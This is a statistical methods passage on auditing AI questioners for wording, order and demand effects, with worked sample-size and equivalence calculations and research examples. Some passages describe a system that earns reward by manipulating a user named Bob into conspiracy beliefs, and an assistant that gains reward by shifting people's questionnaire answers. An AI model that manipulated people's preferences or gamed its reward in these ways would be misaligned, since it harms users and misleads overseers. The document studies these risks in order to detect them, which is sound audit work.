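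One explanation is contrast: wanting no more children seems a weaker reason just after a more compelling one. Another is that people who have just answered a question about birth defects assume the married woman's case doesn't involve one. Both explanations require people to see a defect as the stronger reason. In Norway, however, support was 85.9% for either reason when it came first, and support for the married woman still fell to 75.2% when her case came second. Stark and colleagues therefore had good evidence that order influenced the answers even where neither explanation could account for it. The effect appeared in every country they studied except Japan.

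An older pair of questions, from 1947, asked whether businesses and labour unions should be allowed to spend money on election campaigns.

| Order | Yes for businesses | Yes for unions |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses first | 13.3% | 16.3% |
| Unions first | 23.6% | 23.2% |

Within each row, people treated the two groups almost equally. Schuman and Jacob Ludwig suggested that the second question reminds people to be fair, so they match their answer to the one they just gave. The preference appears only in a comparison of first answers, where unions lead by 23.2% to 13.3%. An assistant that asks every user both questions in the same order would record almost no preference between them.

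Pew Research Center notes that when researchers find a significant order effect, they typically report only the answers of people who got the item first. This keeps the other question from affecting the estimate but discards half the sample, which makes the standard error about 40% larger. The item is also first only within the pair, and other questions may have come before it. The earlier answer is not obviously the better one, either. A person who supports contributions by unions, then thinks about businesses and decides that neither should contribute, may have thought harder about the matter.

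Order effects can leave comparisons between groups largely intact. Stark and colleagues calculated each country's support for a married woman's right to an abortion when the question about her came first and when it came second. The two sets of figures had a correlation of 0.91, so the countries would rank much the same either way, even though the percentages differed by 10 points or more in most of the samples.

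### How many people it takes

Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of people who give a certain answer in two arms of n₁ and n₂ people. The estimated influence is d = p₁ − p₂, and its standard error, which measures how much d would vary by chance from one study to the next, is

SE = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ].

The 95% confidence interval is d ± 1.96 × SE. The formula assumes that each person is assigned separately and answers once. An auditor who assigns whole households or counts several answers from one person has to account for the similarity among those answers.

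When planning a study, the auditor works backwards from the smallest gap that would matter. Two conventions are common. One is to call a gap significant if a gap at least that large would turn up less than 5% of the time when the wording made no difference. The other is to make the study large enough to have an 80% chance of finding the gap if it is real, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of people needed in each arm is then

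n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / d².

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. For Rugg's percentages, the part in square brackets is 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.54 × 0.46 = 0.436. Multiplying by 7.85 and dividing by 0.21² gives 78 people per arm. For a gap of 5 points when both shares are near 50%, 7.85 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05² gives about 1,570 per arm. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many people.

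Solving the same formula for d gives the minimum detectable difference, which is the smallest true difference that a study of a given size would usually detect.

| People per arm | Minimum detectable difference when shares are near 50% |
|---|---|
| 75 | 23 points |
| 100 | 20 points |
| 500 | 9 points |
| 1,570 | 5 points |
| 10,000 | 2 points |

Most of Fowler's tests had about 75 people per version, so they could reliably detect only gaps of about 23 points or more. One test compared two questions about whether people drink. 71% of people said they had ever had at least 12 drinks in a year, while 53% of those given the other version said they had ever averaged more than one drink a month over a year, which is nearly the same thing. The difference is significant, but the 95% interval runs from about 3 to 33 points. Even if the true gap is exactly 18 points, a study of this size would fail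 to find a significant difference about a third of the time.

Significant results from small studies also tend to overstate the true effect. Fowler's drinking test needed an observed gap of about 15 points to reach significance. If the true gap had been 10 points, any significant result in the right direction would have overstated it by at least half. A larger test compared two sets of questions about chronic illness, with about 340 people per version. It also found an 18-point gap, but with a much narrower interval, from 11 to 25 points.

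Many wording effects are too small for studies of either size. In 1974 Schuman and Presser asked whether an opponent of religion should be allowed "to speak", and 65.8% said yes. With "the freedom to speak" instead, 71.7% did. A study needs about 965 people per arm to detect a gap like that reliably. Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022), in *Lack of replication or generalization?*, repeated the test in 11 countries and found the effect in five, including the United States. They attribute the pattern to how much each country's culture values freedom. Whatever the cause, an auditor who tests a questioner on Americans should be careful about applying the result to users elsewhere.

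### What two percentages imply about individuals

As in the smart-lock example, the gap between two arms only sets limits on the share of people whose answer depended on the wording. We can find those limits for Rugg's experiment by imagining that each person could answer both versions afresh. Some would oppose the speeches under either wording, and some would tolerate them under either. Two other groups would contradict themselves by answering "no" to both questions or "yes" to both.

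The 75% who would not allow the speeches are the consistent opponents plus the people who say "no" to either wording. The 54% who would forbid them are the same opponents plus the people who say "yes" to either wording. The 21-point difference is therefore the size of the "no" group minus the size of the "yes" group. The share whose answer depends on the wording is the sum of those two groups.

If nobody says "yes" to both, that share is 21%. At the other extreme, the "yes" group can't exceed 25%, because only 25% answered "yes" to allowing the speeches. The "no" group would then be 46%, for a total of 71%. In general, the share lies between

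|p₁ − p₂| and min(p₁ + p₂, 2 − p₁ − p₂).

The lower limit is exact only if the wording moves everyone it affects in the same direction. That seems unlikely in Rugg's case. Kamoen and colleagues report that with word pairs other than "forbid" and "allow", studies more often find that people tend to agree with whatever the question proposes, and some of Rugg's respondents presumably did too. If 10% would have said "yes" to both questions, 31% would have said "no" to both, and the wording would have decided the answers of 41% of people.

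In the 1989 question about a communist's speech, the percentages were 34% in one arm and 35% in the other, so the share of people who would answer the two versions differently could be anywhere from 1% to 69%. More respondents would make the two percentages more precise but wouldn't narrow that range. Asking each person both versions could narrow it, though the first answer might influence the second.

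### When no difference appears

Auditors will often find no significant difference, and those who work for the questioner's developer may welcome that result, but a study can produce it just by being too small. In Fowler's test of dental questions, 60% of respondents given one version said they had seen a dentist in the past six months, against 57% given the other, and Fowler concluded that the examples had "essentially no effect". The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −12 to +18 points, so the data are compatible with effects nearly as large as Rugg's.

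Research on balanced questions, which mention both sides of an issue, offers a better test case. Schuman and Presser found that support for a law requiring people to lower the heat in their homes during a fuel shortage fell from 38.3% to 29.4% when the question added "or do you oppose such a law?" *Comparing the Quality of Data Obtained by Minimally Balanced and Fully Balanced* (Shaeffer, Krosnick and colleagues, 2005) reports two national telephone surveys that tested whether a brief mention of the other side is enough. Both surveys asked whether the American government was doing enough to protect citizens' rights during the war on terrorism. One version of the question used the short phrase "is or is not doing enough", while the other stated both positions in full. In the first survey, 67.4% of the 479 people who got the short version thought the government was doing enough, compared with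 66.5% of the 487 who got the long one. In the second, the figures were 64.2% of 581 and 63.6% of 585.

These results suggest that the two versions are interchangeable, and the researchers recommend the short one, but they point out that they have only failed to reject the hypothesis of no difference, and only for a single question. Showing that the versions are interchangeable requires an equivalence test, which reverses the burden of proof. The researcher chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter, and tests whether the data rule out a true difference that large in either direction. At the 5% level, they do if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests, each at 5%.

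For Shaeffer and colleagues' surveys, the 90% intervals run from −4.1 to 5.9 points and from −4.0 to 5.2. Both extend past 5 points, so neither survey shows equivalence with a 5-point margin. If the question worked the same way in both surveys, their results can be combined, and the combined interval, from −2.7 to 4.1 points, falls within the margin. An auditor can't choose the margin after seeing the results, because some margin will always be wide enough. Showing equivalence takes more people than finding a difference. If two wordings have exactly the same effect and the shares are near 50%, a study needs about 1,710 people per arm for an 80% chance of showing that they agree to within 5 points.

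Liu and Cho extended the comparison to 16 questions in four formats, including some that mentioned only one side. They found no significant difference on 15 of the questions and described the formats as "statistically indistinguishable". Twelve of the questions had about 500 people per format, enough to detect a gap of about 9 points between any two formats. On one of these twelve, 56% thought the United States was doing all it could to prevent terrorist attacks when the question gave both options in full, compared with 49% when it gave one option and added "or not". This difference may well be chance, since comparing so many questions and formats is bound to produce some gaps of that size. The single significant result is also weak evidence of an effect, because if the tests were independent and wording never mattered, there would still be a 56% chance of at least one significant result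 among 16. Auditors who test many questions should either set a stricter significance threshold for each or specify in advance the few on which they will base their conclusions.

### Pushing people both ways

Some people give the answer they think the questioner wants, which researchers call a demand effect. In a split-ballot experiment, researchers can mistake this for another effect if one version hints more strongly at the answer they hope for. The economists de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, proposed dealing with this problem by applying such pressure deliberately. The researchers tell one random group that they expect high answers and another that they expect low ones, and give a third no hint. In a stronger version, they openly ask people to do them a favour by giving a higher or lower answer than they normally would.

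The average answer people would have given without any pressure should lie between the averages of the two pushed groups. This assumes that people tend to go along with what they believe the researcher wants rather than defy it, and that the deliberate hint is at least as strong as any hint in the ordinary question. The method also gives upper and lower limits for a wording effect. In the smart-lock example, where the two arms recorded 60% and 45%, suppose that deliberate pushing moves the first figure anywhere from 57% to 63% and the second from 42% to 49%. Without demand effects, the gap would then be between 57 − 49 = 8 points and 63 − 42 = 21 points. Buyers trying to please the assistant may therefore account for part of the 15-point gap, but not all of it.

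De Quidt and colleagues applied the method to 11 standard tasks from economics experiments. With the milder hints, the high and low groups differed by 0.13 standard deviations on average. On a yes-or-no question with answers split about evenly, that would be about 6 or 7 percentage points. Explicit requests had a much larger effect. They conclude that ordinary demand effects are probably modest, since few experiments reveal their purpose as plainly as even the milder hints did.

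The limits apply only to influence that works through people's beliefs about what the questioner wants. If "forbid" puts people off because it sounds harsh, the limits don't cover that effect. An auditor could borrow the idea by writing the most leading question possible in each direction and measuring how far apart the answers are. The gap would show how much wording can change answers on that subject, but it would be a true limit only if the questioner never found a more effective wording than the auditor did. That assumption is reasonable for a printed questionnaire, where the auditor can read every question, but not for a system trained by questioning people in millions of conversations.

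### Which version is right

Choosing between two versions of a question takes evidence beyond the gap in their results. Fowler argues that even an expert can't tell just by reading the questions whether a change of wording will matter, or which version is better if it does. For the questions about chronic illness, Fowler had interviewed people about how they understood the wording and found that they disagreed about what counts as a medical "condition". The version that began by asking about doctor's visits avoided this problem, so Fowler trusts its figure of 56% more than the 38% from the standard version.

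Shaeffer and colleagues used a statistical check instead. They reasoned that a better question about citizens' rights should predict people's answers to related questions more accurately, because random error weakens the correlation between answers. In the second survey, the long version predicted answers better for five related questions and the short version for three, a split that could easily be due to chance. The check can detect random error, but it could miss a wording that shifts everyone's answers by the same amount.

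Whether someone has a chronic illness is a fact that medical records could in principle settle, but Rugg's question has no comparable fact to check answers against. The share of Americans in 1941 who opposed speeches against democracy may have been 75%, 54% or something else, and some of them may not have had a view until the interviewer asked. Both versions of the question could also be flawed in the same way. For example, both raise the idea of legal restrictions, and if that alone made people less tolerant, it would have affected both halves of the sample without showing up in the gap between them.

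## A fixed questionnaire as the reference

A split-ballot experiment works because the researcher can set both versions of a question in advance. An AI system that adapts to each person may never ask two people the same question, so an auditor may have no matching answers to compare. The auditor can instead use answers to a fixed protocol as a held-out reference.

### After the interview or instead of it

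The auditor can randomly assign people to policies, let each questioner finish, and then give everyone the same questionnaire. Or the auditor can set aside a random group that never uses the system and answers only the questionnaire.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant that asks about the installer's fee records 60% of buyers as wanting to fit the lock themselves. Ten minutes later, 52% of the same buyers say so on a fixed questionnaire. In a set-aside group, 48% do. Write R(p) for the average record under policy p, F(p) for the average answer to the questionnaire after p, and F(0) for the average answer with no earlier questioning. Then

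R(p) − F(0) = [R(p) − F(p)] + [F(p) − F(0)],

which here is 12 = 8 + 4 points.

The 4-point shift outlasted the interview, though we only know that it lasted ten minutes. The 8 points are the gap between what the assistant recorded and what the same buyers said soon afterwards. A leading question whose effect ended with the interview would produce such a gap, but so would an assistant that misread the answers, or a questionnaire whose own wording biases answers in the opposite direction.

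Suppose there is no set-aside group, and the auditor compares this assistant with one that asks the plain question. The plain-question assistant records 50% of its buyers as preferring self-fitting, and 52% of them choose it on the later questionnaire. The questionnaire results are the same for both assistants, so an auditor who looked only at those would report no influence, even though the two records differ by 10 points. The assistant bases its recommendation on the record, so some buyers could be sent the wrong lock before they see the questionnaire.

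With a questionnaire after the interview, the auditor can compare each person's record with their later answer. A set-aside group doesn't allow this check because nobody in it has a record. But agreement alone can't show whether the system recorded the preferences people already had or changed them.

Recommender systems, which predict how people will rate films or products and then learn from their ratings, have the same problem. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2022), in *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution*, give two conditions for treating ratings as the truth about people's tastes. The ratings should be independent of the system's predictions, and the rated items should be representative. Ratings of horror films by teenagers would fail the second condition for a general film service. The auditor of a questioner should therefore choose the topics, because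 a reference that covers only the topics the system asked about would miss anything it left out.

Only the set-aside group fully meets the independence condition. When the questionnaire follows the interview, the system can't alter its wording, but respondents have just spent several minutes interacting with the system, which may influence their answers.

The set-aside group can be smaller than the group the system questions, but its size limits what the audit can detect. With 9,500 people questioned by the system, 500 set aside and shares near 50%, the minimum detectable difference is about 6.4 percentage points. If the system questioned a million people and the set-aside group stayed at 500, the minimum would only fall to 6.3, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 500. Splitting the original 10,000 people evenly would lower it to 2.8.

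### When the reference questions change the answers

An auditor may also want to ask the fixed questions before the interview, to see where each person started, but answering them can carry over and change how people respond to the interview. In *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, a guide from the 1960s, Campbell and Stanley imagine a cinema audience that fills in a 100-item test of antisemitism and then watches *Gentleman's Agreement*, a film against prejudice. Some people might otherwise have enjoyed the love story without noticing the social problem. The test would draw their attention to it, and the film could then change minds that it would not have changed without the test.

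The few studies available to Campbell and Stanley didn't support this fear. Most found that a test beforehand didn't change the effect of what followed, and the others found that it weakened the effect. One that found a weaker effect was a 1949 study of spelling lessons by the psychologist Richard Solomon, who proposed a way to measure the problem, now called the Solomon four-group design. People are randomly assigned to four groups, two of which answer the fixed questions at the start. One group from each pair then goes through the interview, and all four groups answer the fixed questions at the end.

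These invented results show the share of buyers who say at the end that they would fit the lock themselves:

| | Interviewed by the assistant | Not interviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the fixed questions first | 49% | 49% |
| Did not answer them first | 52% | 48% |

In the bottom row, the interview has an effect of 4 points on people who hadn't filled in the questionnaire first. In the top row the effect is zero, perhaps because buyers who had already stated a view kept to it. An auditor who gave everyone the questionnaire first would therefore miss an effect on ordinary users, who don't fill one in before they talk to an assistant. The difference between the two effects, 0 − 4 = −4 points, is the interaction, which measures how much the earlier questions changed the response to the interview.

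Detecting an interaction takes four times as many people as detecting a difference of the same size between two groups. With shares near 50%, the variance of the interaction is 4 × 0.25/n for groups of n people, twice the variance of a difference between two such groups. Finding a 4-point difference in the bottom row takes about 2,450 people per group, or 4,900 in all, while a 4-point interaction takes about 4,900 per group, or 19,600 in all. Campbell and Stanley think highly of the four-group design but doubt that it is usually worth the effort. In most cases they prefer the bottom row alone, because random assignment already makes the two groups comparable.

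One reason to still question some people beforehand is that people drop out. Suppose that half of 100 buyers want an installer and the other half want to fit the lock themselves. If 20 of those who want an installer lose patience with the repeated questions about fees and leave, 80 buyers reach the final questionnaire, and 50 of them want to fit the lock themselves. That share would appear to have risen by 12.5 points, from 50% to 62.5%, although nobody changed their mind. Earlier answers would show that the buyers who left had wanted an installer.

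Campbell and Stanley also warn against the common mistake of testing each group's before-and-after change separately instead of comparing the changes. Suppose that support for self-fitting rises by 8 points among interviewed buyers and by 6 among the others, with a standard error of 4 points for each rise. Only the first rise is statistically significant, which an auditor could mistake for evidence that the interview had an effect. The estimate of that effect is the difference between the rises, which is 2 points with a standard error of 5.7.

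The four-group design can't measure how the final questionnaire affects people, because every group answers it. An obvious link between the interview and the questionnaire may also produce demand effects. A 1958 experiment by Ellis Page avoided this in schools. Seventy-four teachers rolled a die to decide which pupils would get written comments on an ordinary exam, and the pupils' scores on the next ordinary exam measured the effect. As far as anyone could tell, none of the 2,139 pupils realized they were in an experiment. An auditor could place the reference questions in a routine customer survey, although the sponsor would have to decide whether people's general consent to research covers that.

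### An early test with a language model

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) followed an AI interview with a fixed set of test items. They recruited 388 people and gave each up to five minutes with one of six methods, on one of three subjects: which online articles the person would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or what a valid email address looks like. In three methods, the language model GPT-4 led the conversation by offering examples to judge, asking yes-or-no questions or asking open-ended ones. In a fourth, people wrote a paragraph about their preferences. In the last two, used only for articles, people labeled items from an existing collection.

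Each combination of method and subject had between 19 and 31 people. Everyone then judged the test items for their subject, and GPT-4 predicted those judgements from what the person had told it. On all three subjects, its predictions were better after yes-or-no questions than after written paragraphs, though the difference on bread was not statistically significant.

This comparison has the weakness described above as a measure of how well the system understood people, because GPT-4's questions may have brought people's later judgements into line with the record. Researchers call it auto-induced distributional shift when a system changes people's behaviour in ways that make it easier to predict. Li and colleagues looked for this shift by plotting, for each test item, the share of people who said "yes" after writing a paragraph against the share who said "yes" after AI questioning. The points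 lay around the line of equal shares, and the researchers concluded that AI questioning had not shifted people's preferences.

They reported no statistical test of this conclusion, and the groups were small. They pooled the three AI methods, which gave 92 people against 30 for articles, 91 against 30 for bread and 58 against 26 for email addresses. The minimum detectable difference on a single item near 50% is therefore about 29 points for articles and bread and 33 for email addresses. On an item about bread, the comparison would miss an effect as large as Rugg's 21 points about half the time. Pooling could also hide differences between the methods, for example if yes-or-no and open-ended questions had opposite effects.

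The graph can't make up for the small groups. If AI questioning had no effect, about a third of the article items would still lie more than 10 points from the line by chance. If it moved every item by 10 points, some up and some down, the typical distance would rise from about 10.5 points to 14.5, a difference that is hard to see by eye.

Testing all the items together would make better use of the data. Averaging them helps if the questioning moves most answers in the same direction. With ten items, for example, and a correlation of 0.2 between any two of a person's answers, the study could usually detect an average shift of about 16 points. To detect shifts in opposite directions, an auditor could use a method that Campbell and Stanley compare to drawing from urns. The auditor would keep each person's answers together, shuffle the people between the two arms thousands of times, and record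 how far the items fall from the line after each shuffle. If the real distances exceeded nearly all the shuffled ones, chance would be a poor explanation.

The comparison is also limited because writing a paragraph is itself an elicitation policy. Both groups put their preferences into words before they saw the test items. If that changed their judgements by the same amount in both groups, the points would still lie on the line. A third group that saw only the test items could have tested for such a change.

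Some evidence suggests that writing did not fix people's views. One person wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one that ended in .edu. People who wrote about articles rated how well their paragraph covered the important issues, on a scale from 1 to 7. Their average rating was 5.3 before they saw the test items and 3.9 afterwards. The items presumably raised considerations that people had not thought of. That is useful for testing a prediction, but it means that a reference can add considerations as well as measure the views people already hold.

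While judging the items, people could also look back at what they had told the system. Li and colleagues told them to follow their intuition wherever it conflicted with those earlier answers, but could not check whether they did. Anyone who used the earlier answers as a guide would make the record look more accurate and any influence on those answers appear to last. An auditor who wants to know whether an influence lasts should hide the transcript before giving people the questionnaire.

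### Earlier answers and untouched topics

If people have already answered the fixed questions for some other purpose, the auditor can use those answers as the reference. Cosley and colleagues (2003), in *Is seeing believing?*, used earlier ratings this way on MovieLens, a film recommendation site. Users rated films again while the site showed a predicted rating for each, some of which the researchers had randomly raised or lowered. As Sami (2009) explains in the lecture *Explanations and Interface Variations*, the new ratings tended to shift in the same direction as the alterations, but people could still detect systems that manipulated their predictions.

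Comparing new ratings with the original ones would not have been enough to show this. People who rated a film again gave the same rating only about 60% of the time, so an auditor relying on that comparison would have mistaken ordinary inconsistency for influence. Because the researchers changed the predictions at random, inconsistency should have been about equally common whether a prediction had been raised or lowered, and any difference in ratings between those two cases could be attributed to the change.

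Users' ratings were more consistent when the site showed an accurate prediction, but this may not mean the data was better, because some users may just have been agreeing with the number on the screen. MovieLens users may also have seen predictions when they first rated the films, so the original ratings could have a similar problem, which Adomavicius and colleagues call "preference pollution". That makes the original ratings a doubtful record of what users thought before the site influenced them, though it doesn't invalidate Cosley and colleagues' comparison.

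Earlier answers can also make an experiment more precise. Let r be the correlation between people's earlier and later answers. Subtracting the earlier answer from the later one multiplies the variance of the estimated effect by 2(1 − r), compared with using the later answers alone. Analysis of covariance, which uses the earlier answer to predict the later one and compares what is left over, multiplies it by about 1 − r². If r is 0.7, the factors are 0.6 and 0.51, so a study that would need 1,570 people per arm using later answers alone needs only about 800 with analysis of covariance. If r is 0.3, the factors are 1.4 and 0.91, so subtraction increases the variance, while analysis of covariance still reduces it slightly. Campbell and Stanley usually prefer analysis of covariance for this reason.

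Auditors can set aside topics as well as people. *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, another experiment on MovieLens, randomized films within each user's account and asked users what they expected of films they had not yet seen. Similarly, a system being audited could discuss a random half of a list of topics with each person, and the fixed questionnaire could then cover the whole list. For each topic, the auditor would compare people who had discussed it with people who had not. Someone who says "yes" to everything would contribute to both sides of the comparison, which removes much of the noise. However, topics affect one another. A conversation about price may change what a buyer thinks about installers, and the buyer's answers on undiscussed topics would then no longer show what the buyer thought before.

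### Is the reference any better than the record?

The wording and order of a fixed questionnaire can also influence answers, so if the assistant's record differs from the questionnaire's results, the assistant may have asked a better question. For example, a buyer who learns about lug depth from an assistant may give a more considered answer than one who first sees the term on a form.

Carroll and colleagues show how hard it is to find a baseline that avoids this objection. They define a system as influencing people if their preferences develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. A set-aside group comes close to a baseline of inaction, though its members still have to answer a questionnaire. For a recommender, another possible baseline is showing random items. None of these baselines determines whose preferences should be used to judge whether the influence was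 good or bad.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He objects at first, so the system's first attempt earns a reward of −100. Once he believes the theories he wants more of them, and each further attempt earns 100. After three rounds the total is 100, which is more than the system would have earned by leaving him alone. This outcome is very bad by Bob's original preferences but very good by his later ones. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which preferences a system should serve, and find a weakness in each.

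| Which preferences count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | The system can gain by changing the person early on |
| Those the person ends up with | Any influence is acceptable if the person approves afterwards |
| Those the person started with | The system may hold people to views they would have outgrown |
| Those the person would have developed without the system | The system can't help people improve on that course, and may still influence them badly |
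| Those at each moment, provided the system doesn't change how they develop | The system may be able to do little or nothing |
| Those at each moment, with no regard for the future | Clickbait can still pay, and the system can't plan ahead |
| One set that the designer judges to be correct | Someone has to choose it, and the system may still lead people away from it |
| All that the person could come to have | The system may be able to do nothing |

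The last and most cautious rule allows a policy only if every set of preferences the person might come to have would rate it at least as highly as inaction. In Bob's case, this rules out everything except inaction, because his two sets of preferences disagree about any other policy.

Starting preferences fail as a reference in two ways. First, if Bob already believes conspiracy theories when the system learns what he wants, it will keep him believing them and pull him back if he begins to doubt. Second, if Derek dreams of becoming a poet but would hate the life, a system that serves his original ambition will push him into that life and keep him there, unhappy.

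These examples show that each of the eight rules can fail, but not that every possible rule must, and Carroll and colleagues say only that a straightforward solution may not exist. But the failures follow a pattern that would be hard to avoid. A rule that ignores some of a person's possible preferences can harm the person by the standard of those preferences, while a rule that protects all of them lets any one of them rule out an option.

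The same difficulty arises in an audit. In a Solomon design, the answers before the interview describe people's starting preferences, the answers after it describe their final ones, and the set-aside group suggests what they would have wanted without the system. An auditor who treats any of these as what people really want accepts the weakness listed for it in the table. For example, if the answers before the interview are the standard, everything a buyer has learned about lug depth counts as an error.

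The failures in the table arise when a system pursues a chosen set of preferences as its goal, whereas an auditor only needs a reference to measure against. This distinction holds only as long as nobody trains the system to match the reference. If a developer rewards an assistant for agreeing with people's answers to a later questionnaire, those final preferences become its goal, and it can increase its reward by changing the answers people give.

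A reference also doesn't have to be free of bias to reveal influence. Suppose the fixed questionnaire raises the share who choose self-fitting by 5 points compared with another questionnaire the auditor could have used. If the increase is the same among interviewed and set-aside buyers, it cancels, and the lasting shift is 52 − 48 = 4 points with either questionnaire. But the gap between the assistant's record and the set-aside group depends on the questionnaire, and is 12 points with this one but would be 17 with the other.

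The wording effect doesn't cancel out if the interview changes how people respond to the questionnaire's wording. If a conversation about fees removed the 5-point effect on buyers, a real shift of 4 points towards self-fitting would look like a shift of 1 point away from it. This could easily happen, because in the Dutch experiment Holleman and colleagues found wording effects mainly among people with little education or interest in politics, and an interview may leave people better informed.

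A constant bias also cancels when an auditor follows a system over time. Suppose the assistant records 55% for self-fitting in January and 66% in June, while new set-aside groups give 48% and 51% on the questionnaire. The gap has grown from 7 points to 15. Of the assistant's 11-point rise, 3 points match the change among buyers in general, and the other 8 come from the system or from a change in how it records answers. If the auditor had rewritten the questionnaire in between, nobody could separate those 8 points from the effect of the new wording.

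The system can't steer this reference because it never questions the people who provide it, but they must also be people it hasn't already influenced. Carroll and colleagues point out that asking Bob again after he has come to believe the conspiracy theories would only confirm that he wants more of them. Existing users who skip one interview are therefore a poor set-aside group. The auditor would have to assign people to the group before their first contact with the system and keep them away from it, which becomes difficult once most of their friends use it.

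To find out how much the result depends on the questionnaire's wording, the auditor can write several versions and randomly divide the set-aside group among them. Suppose that three versions give 42%, 48% and 55% for self-fitting, and the assistant records 60%. The gap is then 18, 12 or 5 points depending on the wording, but the assistant's figure is higher than all three. If the third version had given 63%, the direction of the gap would also depend on the wording, and the auditor could not say whether the assistant leans towards self-fitting. Each version needs its own group of about 500 people to detect a gap of about 6 points.

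An auditor who writes all the versions could still choose them to suit a conclusion. To guard against this, the system's developer could write one version and a critic of the system another, before either sees any results. The developer would then find it hard to dismiss a record that falls outside the range of answers to both versions. All the versions could still omit the same option. If each offers a choice only between an installer and the buyer, the audit will miss people who would rather ask the neighbour.

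## Asking the same person again

Comparing groups only sets limits on how many people a wording affected. For the 1989 question about a communist's speech, those limits were 1% and 69%. An auditor who asks the same people both versions can count how many change their answer.

Averages can hide many such changes. Ghafouri and colleagues examined PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were. Two of the requests asked, in slightly different words, how to take an app apart to find its security weaknesses. Their average ratings were 48.2 and 49.3 on a 100-point scale, but 22.2% of the people who rated both gave scores more than 30 points apart. A split-ballot experiment would probably have found no effect. But these people's ratings might have varied just as much if they had rated the same request twice.

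### How often people change their answers anyway

Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, measured how often people change their answer when asked the same question twice. In most of their surveys, people chose between two invented election candidates described by lists of traits, answered several similar questions, and then were asked the first one again, word for word. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23.0% changed their answer, compared with the 50% expected if everyone had chosen at random.

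How often people change their answers when asked again depends on the question and on how much attention they give it. Almost nobody changed their answer about their gender, but 53% changed their position on a long-winded seven-point scale about environmental regulation. Respondents who had two seconds to choose between candidates changed their choice about half the time, compared with 26% for those who had six seconds. An auditor therefore can't use a figure from another survey as the baseline, and needs to measure one for the questions and people in the audit.

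The auditor can randomly assign people to four groups and question each person twice. Two groups get the same wording both times (A then A, or B then B), and the other two get both wordings (A then B, or B then A). Suppose, with invented numbers, that 32% of the people who got both wordings changed their answer, compared with 20% of those who got the same wording twice, a difference of 12 percentage points. With about 206 people on each side of the comparison, a study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large.

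The excess is evidence of influence, but it is not the share of people influenced. Suppose a person says "yes" with probability a under wording A and b under wording B, and answers independently each time. The chance of a change is 2a(1 − a) if A is repeated, 2b(1 − b) if B is repeated, and a(1 − b) + b(1 − a) if the wording changes. Subtracting the average of the first two from the third gives

excess = (a − b)²,

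averaged over everyone in the study. An excess of 0.12 could mean that the wording completely reversed the answers of 12% of people and left the rest alone. It could also mean that the wording moved everyone's chance of saying "yes" by about 35 points, since 0.35² is about 0.12. At least 12% of people were affected, and possibly all of them.

Because the formula squares the difference, the excess also doesn't show the direction of the effect, which has to come from the group averages. If those differ by 5 points, the effects on individuals have a standard deviation of √(0.12 − 0.05²), or about 34 points, so many people must have moved much more than 5 points, some of them probably in the opposite direction.

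The auditor has to repeat both wordings. Suppose each person says "yes" half the time under A and always under B. Half of them change their answer when A is asked twice, and half also change when B follows A, so a baseline from A alone would show no excess change. Nobody changes when B is asked twice, so the average baseline is 25% and the excess is 25 points.

Studies of AI often include a few repeated judgements without this comparison. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of two AI responses on a five-point scale, and later rated some pairs again with the responses in reverse order. They gave the same score in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning. The paper calls this high stability, but with 24 repeats, the true rate for overall similarity could plausibly be from 47% to 82%. Without repeats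 in the original order, nobody can tell how much of the change in scores came from the reversal.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people said which of two AI replies they preferred, then answered the same question about the same pairs three days later. They favoured the same reply in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%), but in only 17 of the 29 (59%) where they had first called one reply "slightly better". The researchers then used only the clearer preferences to test their models. That makes sense for testing, but an auditor who did the same would drop the answers that a leading question could most easily change.

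Ordinary inconsistency can also look like influence in one direction. Epstein (2025) analysed three surveys that questioned 3,427 people twice, and found that second answers tended to move away from the nearer end of the scale, by more than random error could explain. If people who began with extreme views give more moderate answers after an assistant questions them, some of that movement would have happened without the assistant. Auditors could estimate how much by asking a comparison group the same fixed question twice.

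### Memory and carry-over

Jenke and King set out three conditions for treating a changed answer as instability: nothing relevant happened between the two questions, people don't remember the first, and those who drop out are just as stable as those who stay. A longer gap makes forgetting more likely but leaves more time for events and dropouts. In an earlier study with the same short-gap setup, none of 9,472 respondents mentioned seeing a repeated question, which is reassuring, though some may have remembered it without saying so.

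People recognize an identical question more easily than a reworded one, so memory can be mistaken for an effect of wording. Suppose the wording has no effect, and 32% of people would change their answer to either version if they had forgotten the first. If three in eight of those asked the identical question recognize it and repeat their answer, only 20% of that group will change. If nobody recognizes the reworded question, 32% of the other group will change, and memory alone will produce the whole 12-point excess. Memory can also hide an effect of wording, because people who notice that two versions amount to the same question may match their answers to seem consistent, even if the wording would have influenced them had they seen only one version.

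Randomizing the order of the questions shows whether carry-over is a problem. In the smart-lock example, 60% chose to fit the lock themselves in one arm and 45% in the other. Suppose each buyer answers both questions, and answering the first moves the percentage for the second 5 points towards that of the first. The wording that gave 60% gives 55% when it comes second, and the other rises from 45% to 50%. Averaged over both orders, the figures are 57.5% and 47.5%, so the gap shrinks from 15 points to 10. The auditor can recover the 15-point gap from the first answers alone, which form an ordinary split-ballot experiment.

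The auditor can also use the second answers to check whether the first question's wording still has an effect. Among people who get wording A second, the auditor compares those who started with A to those who started with B. If 50% of those who started with A choose self-fitting and 57% of those who started with B do, the first question's wording still has a 7-point effect.

### Spreading the repeats over random groups

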